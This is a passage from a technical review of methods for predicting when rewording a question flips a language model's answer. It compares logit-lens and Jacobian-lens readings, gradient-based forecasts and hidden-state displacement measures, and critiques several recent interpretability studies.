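For every pair, they applied the logit lens to both versions and recorded the first layer at which the top token differed. They also calculated a Cascading Amplification Index,

$$\text{CAI} = \frac{1}{L - \ell_0}\sum_{\ell=\ell_0}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_{\ell+1} > \Delta_\ell],$$

where $\ell_0$ is the first divergence layer and $\Delta_\ell$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of token probabilities at layer $\ell$, a measure of difference that is 0 when they are identical. The index is the share of later steps at which the difference grows. In the invented example, the gap between the two scores grows in two of the five steps after layer 3, so an index based on that gap would be 0.4. Unlike gain, it ignores the size of each increase.

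| Model | Right to wrong | Mean first divergence layer, changed pairs | Mean first divergence layer, other pairs | AUROC, first divergence | AUROC, CAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 9.1 | 11.6 | 0.579 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 13.0 | 14.7 | 0.540 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0.605 | 0.560 |

The pairs whose answers went wrong diverged about two layers earlier on average. This difference is statistically significant in all three models, but the distributions overlap so much that the difference hardly helps predict individual cases. The best result in the table, 0.679, is well below the 0.82 that entropy reached on X-ray questions, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

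These AUROCs may also partly reflect problem difficulty rather than instability alone, because the study's definition of "other" pairs includes problems that a model got wrong in both versions. Han and colleagues don't compare either predictor with the answer margin. Both predictors require the altered version, and CAI needs a complete run of it.

The differences between the two versions grew in later layers. In Mistral, the average divergence for changed pairs was about 1.7 times that for stable pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times at the final layer. Part of this growth is inevitable, since two runs that produce different answers must have different probabilities at the end. The much smaller ratio at layer 4 is more informative for a forecaster.

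### Can a failure be traced to one layer?

Han and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible for the failures, using 60 from each model. In activation patching, they ran the altered problem but replaced hidden states at the changed tokens with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen.

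In a second experiment, they switched off parts of the model instead. For each layer, they set the output of either the attention operation or the small network that follows it to zero, then checked whether the answer became correct. For 46 of Llama's 60 failures, switching off the small network in at least one layer corrected the answer. Switching off attention corrected more failures than switching off the small network in Mistral (27 versus 21), but fewer in Qwen (24 versus 29).

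Han and colleagues conclude that failures are localised in Llama but spread through Mistral and Qwen. The patching results support this, but the switching-off results are harder to interpret. Disabling a component rescued nearly half of Qwen's failures, even though inserting hidden states from the successful run rescued none. Each failure also had 28 or 32 chances to be rescued, one at each layer, and an answer balanced between two options may change after almost any disturbance. Repeating the experiment on altered problems that the model answered correctly would show how often the same disturbance makes the answer wrong.

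They also tried to repair the models by adding the average difference between original and altered hidden states at selected layers. This corrected 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The order fits the patching results, but they tested only one model of each kind, so some other difference between the models could also explain it. A layer that is useful in one model may be useless in another, so a forecaster has to choose the layer separately for each model.

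### Late changes of preference

The first divergence layer can be misleading, because the top tokens that differ may have nothing to do with the answer. Tracking two particular answers avoids this. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did so for factual questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording and incorrectly in a paraphrase. The paraphrases came from a small language model trained to preserve a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. On one dataset, a single paraphrase caused an error in 40% of the questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, and at least one of five paraphrases did so in 87%. Ordinary users would see fewer errors, because their wordings aren't designed to cause them.

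At each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate

$$\Delta_\ell = \ln p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \ln p_\ell(\text{incorrect}),$$

where each probability is for the first token of an answer. This equals the difference between the two logits, so it is the same kind of score as yes minus no. In one example, the correct answer was "Greek", but one paraphrase led the model to answer "film" and another "English". The scores for the original and the paraphrases were similar in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the original moved towards "Greek" and the paraphrases moved towards the wrong answers.

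The evidence consists of a few selected cases, which *Hallucination-R1* presents as diagnosis rather than proof of a cause. The small differences in the early layers could mean that the two wordings lead to similar states, or that the logit lens can't read those layers. A tuned lens would help distinguish these explanations.

For open questions, this score can't forecast a failure, because nobody knows which wrong token to track until the model produces it. Yes/no questions don't have this problem, since both candidates are known in advance. If preferences usually shift late in yes/no questions too, the last few layers deserve the most attention, but their scores are also the closest to the final margin and so add the least information to it.

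### One reading, two answers

A lens can show the same leading answer for two wordings just before the model answers them differently. The clearest example is in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, which asked Llama-3.2-3B to count a word that appeared ten times in a list. The table gives the digit or number with the highest logit-lens score just before and just after layer 26 of 28.

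| Instruction | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" version | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List placed first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" version | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple version | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Before layer 26, the lens reads 10 for both the original and the "how many" version, but the model answers 14 to one and 10 to the other. Even after that layer, when the lens reads 8, the model answers 8 for two instructions and 10 for a third.

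One explanation is that two cases can have the same number ahead but by different margins. For the first two instructions, the small network in layer 26 pushed towards 14 and away from 10, by 1.75 and 1.06 logits. Such a push changes the answer only if it is larger than the lead 10 has over 14 at that point. If so, the size of the lead would have distinguished the two cases better than which number was ahead, which is another reason to give a forecaster scores instead of signs. But the pushes also differed in size, and a lens reading taken before layer 26 can't show how large the push will be.

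The original instruction also shows that the top-ranked answer can change in the late layers. The number 14 moved into first place at layer 22, fell behind 10 at layers 24 and 25, and returned to first place at layer 26. A researcher who stopped at layer 25 would have predicted the correct answer. Throughout, a linear probe could recover the true count from the hidden states with high accuracy, even when the lens ranked a wrong number first. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use for its answer, while a lens estimates what the answer would be.

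Separating the list items with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces also made the model answer 10 each time, and the small network in layer 26 then pushed towards the correct answer. That network is only part of the cause of the error. When its output was set to zero for ten words in the original format, the scores moved 2.25 logits towards the correct answer, but the model still answered 14. The study used one prompt per condition, so it can show that the same reading may precede two different answers, but not how often this happens.

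### What the Jacobian lens measures

The J-lens does not solve this problem, even though it is built from gradients, which measure sensitivity, because its matrix $J_\ell$ is the same for every prompt. If two questions have the same hidden state at a layer, they get the same J-lens score at that layer, even if later layers process them differently.

Gurnee and colleagues used an average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how that prompt uses the concept, and they wanted only the general tendency. The J-lens therefore shows which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say across many possible contexts. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while following an instruction to introspect, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The readings are noisy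 and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and they switch to the next token in the last few.

The J-lens average includes later positions, so for a yes/no question, a high score for "yes" could reflect a word the model might say later rather than the first word of its answer. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) reads the J-lens at the last position of the prompt and warns against treating the result as a next-token prediction. A study of answer flips could instead fit a version of the lens that includes only the current position. It could also check whether words such as "unclear", which a yes-minus-no score would miss, rank highly before unstable answers.

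Averaging over prompts can also hide directions that matter for a flip. Suppose moving a hidden state along some direction raises the yes-minus-no score by 2 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The J-lens misses this direction because its average effect is 0, but would detect one that raises the score by only 0.5 in every prompt. Questions with opposite meanings might cause this kind of cancellation. For example, evidence of fluid should push the answer towards yes for "Is there an effusion?" and towards no for "Is the chest free of effusion?" Measuring a direction's effect on a particular prompt requires that prompt's own gradient.

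### The dispute over the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as a refinement of the logit lens that can uncover meaningful content in earlier layers. An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium found no such benefit. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers compared in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

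Doing worse at next-token prediction is only weak evidence against the J-lens, because it isn't meant for that. But it also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which should have suited it. The replication built the lens from at most 150 text sequences instead of 1,000. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because going from 30 to 150 sequences made almost no difference.

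The choice of model may matter more. The logit lens already works reasonably well on GPT-2, so the J-lens has less to correct, and both versions of GPT-2 are tiny by current standards. Other researchers have reproduced several of the original J-lens findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger model, with a lens built from only 25 prompts. The two results could both hold if the J-lens is good at revealing the concepts a large model is using but not at predicting a small model's next token. Predicting a yes or a no is closer to the second task. Anyone who wants to use a J-lens to predict flips should therefore first check, on their own model, how often each lens's reading at each layer matches the final answer.

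Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain which directions the average preserves. They point out that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the Jacobians in it, and in four open language models they found that it did not. They then split the strength of the lens's response to a direction $v$ into three factors:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

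Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final hidden states. The factor $\rho_\tau(v)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how steady the effect is across later token positions. The factor $\rho_c(v)$ does the same across contexts. In the example above, the direction with effects of +2 and −2 has a large $a$ but a $\rho_c$ of 0, so its response is 0. The direction with a constant effect of 0.5 has a $\rho_c$ of 1 and a response of 0.5.

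They tested the theory by training two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by hidden variables. They could make each variable's influence longer-lasting, steadier or more dependent on context, and the lens generally ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted. The experiments don't show how well the factors describe a large language model answering real questions. But the decomposition is exact, and it implies that a J-lens responds least to effects that depend on context. Rewording a question changes its context, so the lens may be poorly suited to predicting which answers will change.

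### Comparing a lens with the margin

None of the studies discussed here tests whether a lens predicts yes/no flips better than the answer margin does. The comparison of internal consistency with output scores comes closest to a fair test, but it concerns predicting correctness rather than flips. *Fragile Reasoning* predicts the effects of altered wording, but it uses paired measurements and numerical answers, and it does not include the answer margin as a baseline.

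Anyone who already has flip labels could easily run the missing experiment. Each logit-lens score is a single comparison of a hidden state with a stored vector, so scoring all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct takes barely more compute than running the original question. The experimenter would fit one classifier on the final margin and the direction of the answer, and another on the same inputs plus the settling layer, the number of sign changes and the internal consistency. A paired bootstrap, as for probes, would show whether the extra inputs raise the AUROC.

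An answer that settles at a late layer will often have a small final margin, because few layers remain to increase it. The settling layer could therefore predict flips well on its own but add nothing to a prediction that already uses the margin. Comparing early-settling and late-settling answers within narrow bands of the margin, such as 0.5 to 1.0, would show whether the settling layer helps predict flips among answers with similar margins.

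## Estimating the change from gradients

A gradient can estimate how far a rewording will move the margin, which a lens cannot. The gradient must come from the model's run on that question, not from an average over many prompts like the one the Jacobian lens uses.

### The first-order forecast

Let $h$ be the hidden state at one layer and token position for the original question, and $d$ the displacement that a rewrite causes there. Let $m(h)$ be the lead of the original answer over its rival, so that a negative value means a flip. The gradient $g$ lists how fast this margin changes as each number in $h$ moves. Software calculates it with a backward pass, which works back from the margin through the later layers. The first-order Taylor expansion treats these rates as constant:

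$$m(h + d) \approx m(h) + g \cdot d.$$

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the margin is 0.8, the gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$ and the displacement is $(-1, 2)$. The predicted change is $-0.5 - 0.4 = -0.9$, so the new margin is −0.1 and the answer flips. If the displacement is $(1, -2)$ instead, the predicted change is +0.9, so the margin rises to 1.7 and the answer stays the same.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the size of the predicted change using only the lengths of the two vectors:

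$$|g \cdot d| \le \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert = 0.539 \times 2.236 \approx 1.20.$$

The bound is 1.20 for both displacements, because reversing a vector doesn't change its length. This is larger than the margin of 0.8, so the bound allows a flip in both cases, although only one displacement causes one. The bound limits the size of the change but doesn't give its sign. It is also very loose for most directions in a real model. If $d$ pointed in a random direction among the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the change would typically be about a sixtieth of the bound.

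This is a paired forecast, because it needs the displacement. For a one-prompt forecast, the experimenter could estimate from training questions how displacements usually vary. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix and their average is zero, the predicted shift in the margin has a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{g^\top \Sigma\, g}.$$

The margin baseline assumes that $s$ is the same for every question, but the gradient could provide a separate estimate for each one. In the example, if the two coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, then $s$ is 0.54 and one paraphrase flips the answer 7% of the time. A question with the same margin but a gradient twice as long has a flip risk of 23%. The studies below don't test these per-question estimates.

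### Does a large bound explain sensitivity?

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses the bound to explain why language models react to wording at all. It applies the bound to the log-probability of the correct answer, so it measures changes in confidence rather than flips. For a yes/no question, the gradient of an answer's log-probability is the gradient of its margin multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. This factor is 0.31 at a margin of 0.8 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Confident answers therefore tend to have small bounds, and much of the success of a forecaster built on the bound could come from the margin.

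They tested 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters on 500 examples from each of five datasets. They put each question from the four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates, with openings such as "Please answer the following question" and "Could you provide a response to the following question". In Llama-3.2-3B, the displacement between templates grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose, as it did across the layers of the other models.

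Liu and Chu conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, which makes it hard to keep the difference in log-probability near zero. They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier whose layers mostly bring images of the same class closer together.

The distances for image vectors and hidden states are not directly comparable. The image vectors were rescaled to length 1 before their distances were measured, but the hidden states cannot have been, because a displacement of 70 is impossible between vectors of length 1. Without rescaling, the distance between two hidden states doubles when both double in length, even if the angle between them stays the same, and hidden states usually do get longer as each layer adds to the residual stream. The templates also differ in more than phrasing. Some end in "Answer:" and others in the text of the last option, so the final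 hidden states can belong to different tokens.

A more basic objection is that a large upper bound allows a large change but doesn't mean one will occur. When Liu and Chu tracked the log-probability of a random digit instead of an answer option, for example, the bound was higher but the actual change was much smaller.

The bound does correlate with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity, when they compare whole models. For each question, PromptSensiScore is the share of template pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. On yes/no questions, this equals the pairwise disagreement rate. Within each model family, models with a higher bound, averaged over layers, tended to have a higher score. But each family has only two or three models, and a correlation between averages can hide the opposite pattern among individual questions, as these invented figures show:

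| Model | Bounds for three questions | Disagreement rates | Average bound | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 10, 12 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 18, 20, 22 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 20 | 0.4 |

Model B has a higher average bound than the other model but is less stable, even though within each model the questions with higher bounds are more stable. Showing that the bound can forecast stability for single questions would require ranking the questions within one model by their bounds and comparing the resulting AUROC with the margin's.

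Liu and Chu also rank kinds of rewording by the displacement they cause. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, and then by paraphrases in which GPT-5.4 replaced one to three words. Moving the answer instructions to the front of the prompt had a larger effect than altering a few words near the end. The main text reports that edits that shift the positions of tokens cause larger displacements than synonyms, but the appendix reports the opposite for every model and dataset, so it is unclear which has the larger effect. A ranking by displacement doesn't show which rewordings cause the most flips, because it leaves out the direction of the displacement.

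A similar problem affects their finding that, in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. A template could raise the yes and no logits equally, which would leave the margin unchanged.

Liu and Chu also tried to show that displacement causes sensitivity. They used activation patching to overwrite one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from another version of the prompt, which sets the displacement there to zero. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of school science questions, the two versions differed before patching by an average of 2.49 nats in the log-probability of the correct answer. The difference fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. The other models showed the same pattern.

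The overwritten state therefore carries much of the wording's effect. But setting a displacement to zero removes both its direction and its length, so the experiment can't show that the effect comes from the length. Testing that would require changing the direction while keeping the length fixed, as Hu and colleagues did in some of their interventions.

### A failed forecast in Qwen3-32B

Hu and colleagues first tried a first-order forecast that includes direction on their multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-32B had answered these correctly in the original wording, but 193 of the 2,394 rewrites made the answer wrong. If $m_j$ is the correct option's lead over wrong option $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of that lead, their risk score is

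$$R = \max_j \frac{-g_j \cdot d}{m_j}.$$

The score $R$ is the predicted fall in the lead divided by the lead, so a value above 1 means a wrong answer is predicted. In the two-number example, $R$ is $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ for the displacement that flips the answer and $-1.125$ for the reverse displacement.

They measured the displacement and gradients at the last prompt token, halfway through the model. The resulting AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original margin alone. $R$ almost never exceeded 1, so predicting a failure only when it did would have missed nearly all of the 193 failures.

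This result is especially poor because the formula for $R$ already includes the margin. If the predicted fall had been the same positive number in every case, $R$ would have ranked the cases exactly as the margin does and scored 0.869, so the predicted falls made the ranking worse.

### Why a linear forecast can miss

A gradient describes very small changes, but a rewording replaces whole words and can move the hidden state a long way. Suppose the margin along the straight line between the two hidden states is

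$$m(x) = 0.8 + 0.1x - 0.5x^2,$$

with the original at $x = 0$ and the rewrite at $x = 2$. The slope at the original is 0.1, so the forecast for the rewrite is 1.0. The true margin is −1.0. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound fails too, because it limits the change to 0.2 when the margin actually falls by 1.8. Liu and Chu's bound has the same weakness, since it leaves out every term of the Taylor expansion after the first.

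The forecast goes wrong here because the slope changes along the path, from 0.1 at the start to −1.9 at the end. Path integration corrects for this by averaging the gradient over points between the two states:

$$\int_0^1 g(h + td) \cdot d \; dt.$$

In the example, the average slope is −0.9, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of −1.8.

Path integration can't correct for what the last token's hidden state leaves out. A rewrite also changes the hidden states at earlier positions, and later layers can still bring that information to the last position. If attention in layer 40 brings in information from "radiographic", the last token's displacement at layer 32 won't include it. The experimenter could sum gradient times displacement over all positions, but there is no natural way to pair the tokens of two wordings with different lengths.

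Hu and colleagues later measured both kinds of error at layer 54 of 64, using 601 pairs of original and rewritten questions from ReClor, a reading test that requires logical reasoning. For each pair, they inserted the rewrite's last-token state into the run on the original question and compared the effect with that of the full rewrite.

| Quantity | Average size, in logits |
|---|---|
| Effect of the full rewrite on the margin | 1.15 |
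| Effect of the inserted state alone | 0.90 |
| Error of a single gradient in predicting the inserted state's effect | 0.18 |
| Error of path integration in predicting the same effect | 0.13 |
| Difference between the effects of the full rewrite and the inserted state | 0.39 |

Path integration reduced the gradient's error by about a quarter, to 0.13. The method would be exact in perfect arithmetic, so the remaining error probably comes from the limited precision of the model's 16-bit numbers. The rest of the prompt mattered more, because the effect of inserting the state differed from the effect of the full rewrite by 0.39 on average, and a better gradient estimate could not remove that difference.

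Liu and Chu's overwriting experiment fits this explanation. Overwriting the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model removed a third of the difference between prompts, while overwriting it three quarters of the way through removed 71%. An earlier state probably captures less of the difference because more layers remain in which other positions can contribute. The same problem may have spoiled the forecast at layer 32, although Hu and colleagues measured these errors only at layer 54.

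Gradients were more useful at that later layer. On the ReClor rewrites, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.954, and a predictor that also used the displacement at two layers reached 0.974. Adding the gradient forecast raised this to 1.000. But only 14 rewrites made the answer wrong, so the perfect score is weak evidence. The method also requires knowing the correct answer.

### Other measures of sensitivity

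Several other measures based on Jacobians need only one wording. None of the studies behind them tested whether the measure predicts individual flips.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, measure how sensitive the output probabilities are to the final hidden state. Their Token Constraint Bound is

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert J \rVert_F}, \qquad \lVert J \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i o_i^2 \lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2,$$

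where $J$ is the Jacobian of the probabilities, $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ is its stored vector, $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of these vectors and $\epsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. A larger $\delta$ means that the hidden state can move further before the probabilities change by $\epsilon$, to a first-order approximation.

If yes and no share all the probability, the formula reduces to

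$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2}\, p(1-p)\, \lVert w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}} \rVert}.$$

The distance between the two stored vectors is the same for every question, so only $p$ varies. Like entropy, $\delta$ therefore gives the same ranking of yes/no questions as the margin, and it can add information only when other tokens have a noticeable share of the probability.

When many tokens are plausible, $\delta$ can be misleading. On 309 varied prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, $\delta$ had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability and −0.40 with the margin, so the least decided predictions appeared the most stable. If thousands of tokens share the probability, no single probability changes much, but another token can easily overtake the top one. On 360 prompts with confident predictions, $\delta$ had a correlation of +0.62 with the margin.

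*Beyond Confidence* tests accuracy, including accuracy on altered prompts. The researchers revised prompts for ambiguous questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to increase both accuracy and $\delta$. After the revisions, altering the prompts reduced performance by 10% instead of 30%. But the revisions also raised the average margin from 1.5 to 4.0, so the improvement doesn't show that $\delta$ provides information beyond the margin. In one arithmetic problem, adding the clarification "7 days" changed the model's answer from correct to wrong and raised $\delta$ from 8 to 47. A prediction can therefore be stable under small changes to its hidden state and still differ from the answer to another wording.

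Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, apply a Jacobian to attention instead. An attention head gives each token it reads a weight $a_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The trace of their Jacobian, which measures how easily the weights move, is

$$1 - \sum_i a_i^2.$$

A head with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.18, and one that attends equally to ten tokens scores 0.9. The method, HeadEntropy, averages this score over tokens and heads and needs no backward pass. "Stable" here refers to training. The hypothesis is that wrong answers are more likely to rely on diffuse heads, which further training would still change.

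Across five models and five datasets, HeadEntropy's average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.736, compared with 0.646 for token entropy. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset and the closest of the five to yes/no questions, HeadEntropy's average was 0.632. Token entropy did better than HeadEntropy for Llama-3.1-8B.

Diffuse heads might also indicate that an answer is likely to flip, because the same Jacobian describes how far attention would shift if a rewording changed a head's scores. But the trace doesn't measure how much a rewording changes those scores. It can also be higher for longer prompts, because each head can spread its attention over more tokens, so a study of flips would have to control for length.

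Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, trace a prediction back to individual words in the prompt. The influence of input token $t$ is

$$\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert,$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to that token's input vector, and $v$ selects the output of interest. Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the stored vector of one output token, which gives the sensitivity of that token's logit. Temperature Scope measures the sensitivity of the model's overall confidence. Fisher Scope uses a different formula to cover all the output probabilities.

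The evidence consists of attribution examples, mostly from a Llama-3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, and includes no test on flips or correctness. In one example, Semantic Scope traced the prediction "truthful" mainly to the word "deceive" in the instructions. For one French sentence, running the model took 0.9 seconds, Temperature Scope 1.4 seconds and Fisher Scope 153 seconds, long enough to run the model on about 170 paraphrases.

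For a yes/no question, setting $v$ to $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$ would show which words the logit margin is most sensitive to. The influence score is a length, so it has the same limitation as the Cauchy-Schwarz bound. Keeping the gradient $g_t$ itself would preserve the direction and give a forecast for replacing one word with another,

$$g_t \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}),$$

where $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are the input vectors of the two words. This gradient passes through the whole network, so it includes effects that reach the answer through other positions. One backward pass could rank hundreds of single-token synonyms by how much they should reduce the lead of the current answer. Replacing a word is still a large step, so the individual forecasts may be poor, but the experimenter could run the few highest-ranked synonyms to see whether any of them flips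 the answer.

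## Comparing the original and the rewrite inside the model

After their gradient forecast failed, Hu and colleagues measured how the displacement changes as it passes through the later layers. Their paired predictor combines three numbers: the margin on the original question, the size of the displacement entering a short block of layers, and the gain across that block.

### The three measurements

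Let $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ be the hidden states at the last prompt token after layer $\ell$, for the original and the rewrite. In Qwen3-32B the block, or window, runs from layer 52 to layer 54, and the measurements are

$$D_{\text{in}} = \lVert h'_{52} - h_{52} \rVert, \qquad D_{\text{out}} = \lVert h'_{54} - h_{54} \rVert, \qquad G = \frac{D_{\text{out}}}{D_{\text{in}} + \epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the displacement has size 10 at layer 52 and size 14 at layer 54, the gain is 1.4.

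The margin is the correct option's lead over its strongest rival,

$$M = \min_{j \neq y} (z_y - z_j),$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct option and $j$ runs over the three wrong ones. Hu and colleagues standardise the three measurements and fit a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe but only three inputs. It converts this weighted sum into a risk of failure:

$$\Lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_M \tilde{M} + \beta_D \tilde{D}_{\text{in}} + \beta_G \tilde{G}.$$

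In the fitted model, a larger margin lowers the risk, and a larger displacement or gain raises it. Suppose the weights were −1.5 for margin, 0.5 for displacement and 1.0 for gain, with a constant of −3.5. A rewrite with average values for all three would have a risk of 3%. If its margin were one standard deviation below average, its displacement half a standard deviation above, and its gain one standard deviation above, $\Lambda$ would be $-3.5 + 1.5 + 0.25 + 1.0 = -0.75$ and the risk would be 32%. With the same margin and displacement but an average gain, the risk would be 15%.

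A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so $M$ equals the answer margin when the model answers the original wording correctly. Hu and colleagues keep only questions that the model originally answers correctly, so a flip from wrong to right would not appear in their data. To forecast flips in both directions, an experimenter could replace the correct answer's lead with the lead of the answer the model gave to the original wording, which would also remove the need for an answer key.

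### Results on six families of rewrites

The main experiment uses 500 MMLU questions. Wang and Zhao (2024), in *RUPBench*, had already altered these questions in nine ways, and Hu and colleagues used six of those ways. The last two columns show how often each kind of rewrite made a correct answer wrong.

| Family | Change | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-cleft | "The dog chased the cat" becomes "What the dog chased was the cat" | 11.8% | 10.1% |
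| It-cleft | "It was the dog that chased the cat" | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Red herring | Adds a plausible but irrelevant detail | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| StressTest | Adds phrases such as "and true is true" | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| CheckList | Adds web addresses or social media handles | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Compound | Adds conjunctions and quantifiers | 5.0% | 4.9% |

Hu and colleagues trained the classifier without the question or the family of rewrites it would be tested on. To score a red herring in one question, for example, they trained it only on other questions and the other five families. The classifier therefore could not succeed by recognising a question or a type of rewrite from its training data.

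| Model | Questions | Rewrites | Failures | AUROC, margin alone | AUROC, paired predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 399 | 2,394 | 193 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 428 | 2,568 | 185 | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The paired predictor cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 13.1% to 4.7% in Qwen and from 21.3% to 9.0% in Gemma. In Qwen, AUROC was between 0.945 and 0.959 for every held-out family of rewrites. Adding the rewrite's family as an input did not improve the classifier, which suggests that the three measurements relate to failure in much the same way across the six families.

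The improvement comes late in the model. The next table gives Qwen's AUROC for predictors that stop at different layers.

| Last layer used | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin and displacement at this layer | 0.869 | 0.874 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Margin, displacement at the previous measured layer, and gain | 0.869 | 0.877 | 0.906 | 0.923 | 0.953 | 0.916 |

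At layer 40, the displacement does not improve predictions beyond what the margin gives, although the rewrite has already passed through more than 60% of the model. In Gemma the displacement helps earlier, from layer 38 to layer 45 of 60, but a forecaster still has to run three quarters of the model on the rewrite.

A diagnostic experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that failures might be predicted without measuring the late growth of the displacement. They predicted this growth from the displacement's earlier course, with a correlation of 0.80 between predicted and actual growth. A failure model that used the predicted growth had an AUROC of 0.922. They treat this result as exploratory, and the method would still need the rewrite.

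Other studies also find that displacement carries some information. *TokDrift* (2025) altered the naming and spacing of program code. The models were most sensitive to certain spacing changes, which also produced middle-layer states that differed strongly from the originals. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) introduced typing errors, scanning errors and sound-alike words into mathematics problems and other test questions. It measured distance as the angle between the original and altered hidden states, averaged over all tokens. In Phi-3.5, which has 32 layers, this distance barely separated failures from successes in the first 14 layers for most kinds of error. The separation peaked in the last few layers, typically at 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.66 if the distances are normally distributed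 with equal spread.

A model with larger displacement isn't necessarily less stable than another model. On three other kinds of typing error, the distance between the original and the rewrite at the final layer was four to five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5, yet Llama kept 87–90% of its correct answers and Phi-3.5 kept only 60–72%. The weights for displacement and gain therefore have to be fitted, or at least rescaled, for each model.

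### Comparing rewrites of the same question

Some of the 0.953 comes from recognising fragile questions, since a question with a small margin may fail under many rewrites. Hu and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing rewrites of the same question, which share its margin and difficulty. In Qwen, 92 questions had both failed and successful rewrites. Pairing each failed rewrite with each successful rewrite of the same question gave 625 pairs.

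| Measurement | Share of pairs in which the failure scored higher |
|---|---|
| Type of rewrite only | 0.621 |
| Displacement at layer 52 | 0.680 |
| Gain from layer 52 to layer 54 | 0.778 |
| Displacement and gain, standardised and added | 0.814 |

The margin would score exactly 0.5 here because both members of every pair have the same margin. Any one-prompt forecast would also score 0.5, whatever probe or lens it uses, because it gives each question a single score. The 0.814 measures information about the particular rewording, which only a paired forecast can use.

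Gain was also more informative than displacement in a conditional logistic regression, which compares outcomes only within each question. A one-standard-deviation increase in log gain multiplied the odds of failure by 5.46, compared with 2.54 for log displacement.

### Doubts about the window and the rewrites

The main result is probably somewhat too high because Hu and colleagues chose layers 52 to 54, where the predictor did best on these same questions. They held out families and questions when fitting the weights, but not when choosing the window. Still, the window from layer 50 to layer 52 gave an AUROC of 0.923, well above the margin's 0.869, so the choice of window is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

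As with lens readings, the best layers differ between models. A classifier trained on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.900 on Gemma's failures when Hu and colleagues used each model's own window of layers, and 0.811 when they used Qwen's relative depth for both.

A more serious problem is that many of the rewrites may change the question. Hu and colleagues later used AI assistance to audit 100 questions and their 600 rewrites. They accepted all the CheckList and StressTest rewrites and 61 of the 100 red herrings, but rejected every compound, it-cleft and wh-cleft rewrite. Wang and Zhao had accepted a rewrite when at least six of ten reviewers approved it, but their published examples include a compound version of a riddle that reads "If What is always slow to come , but never actually happens ?"

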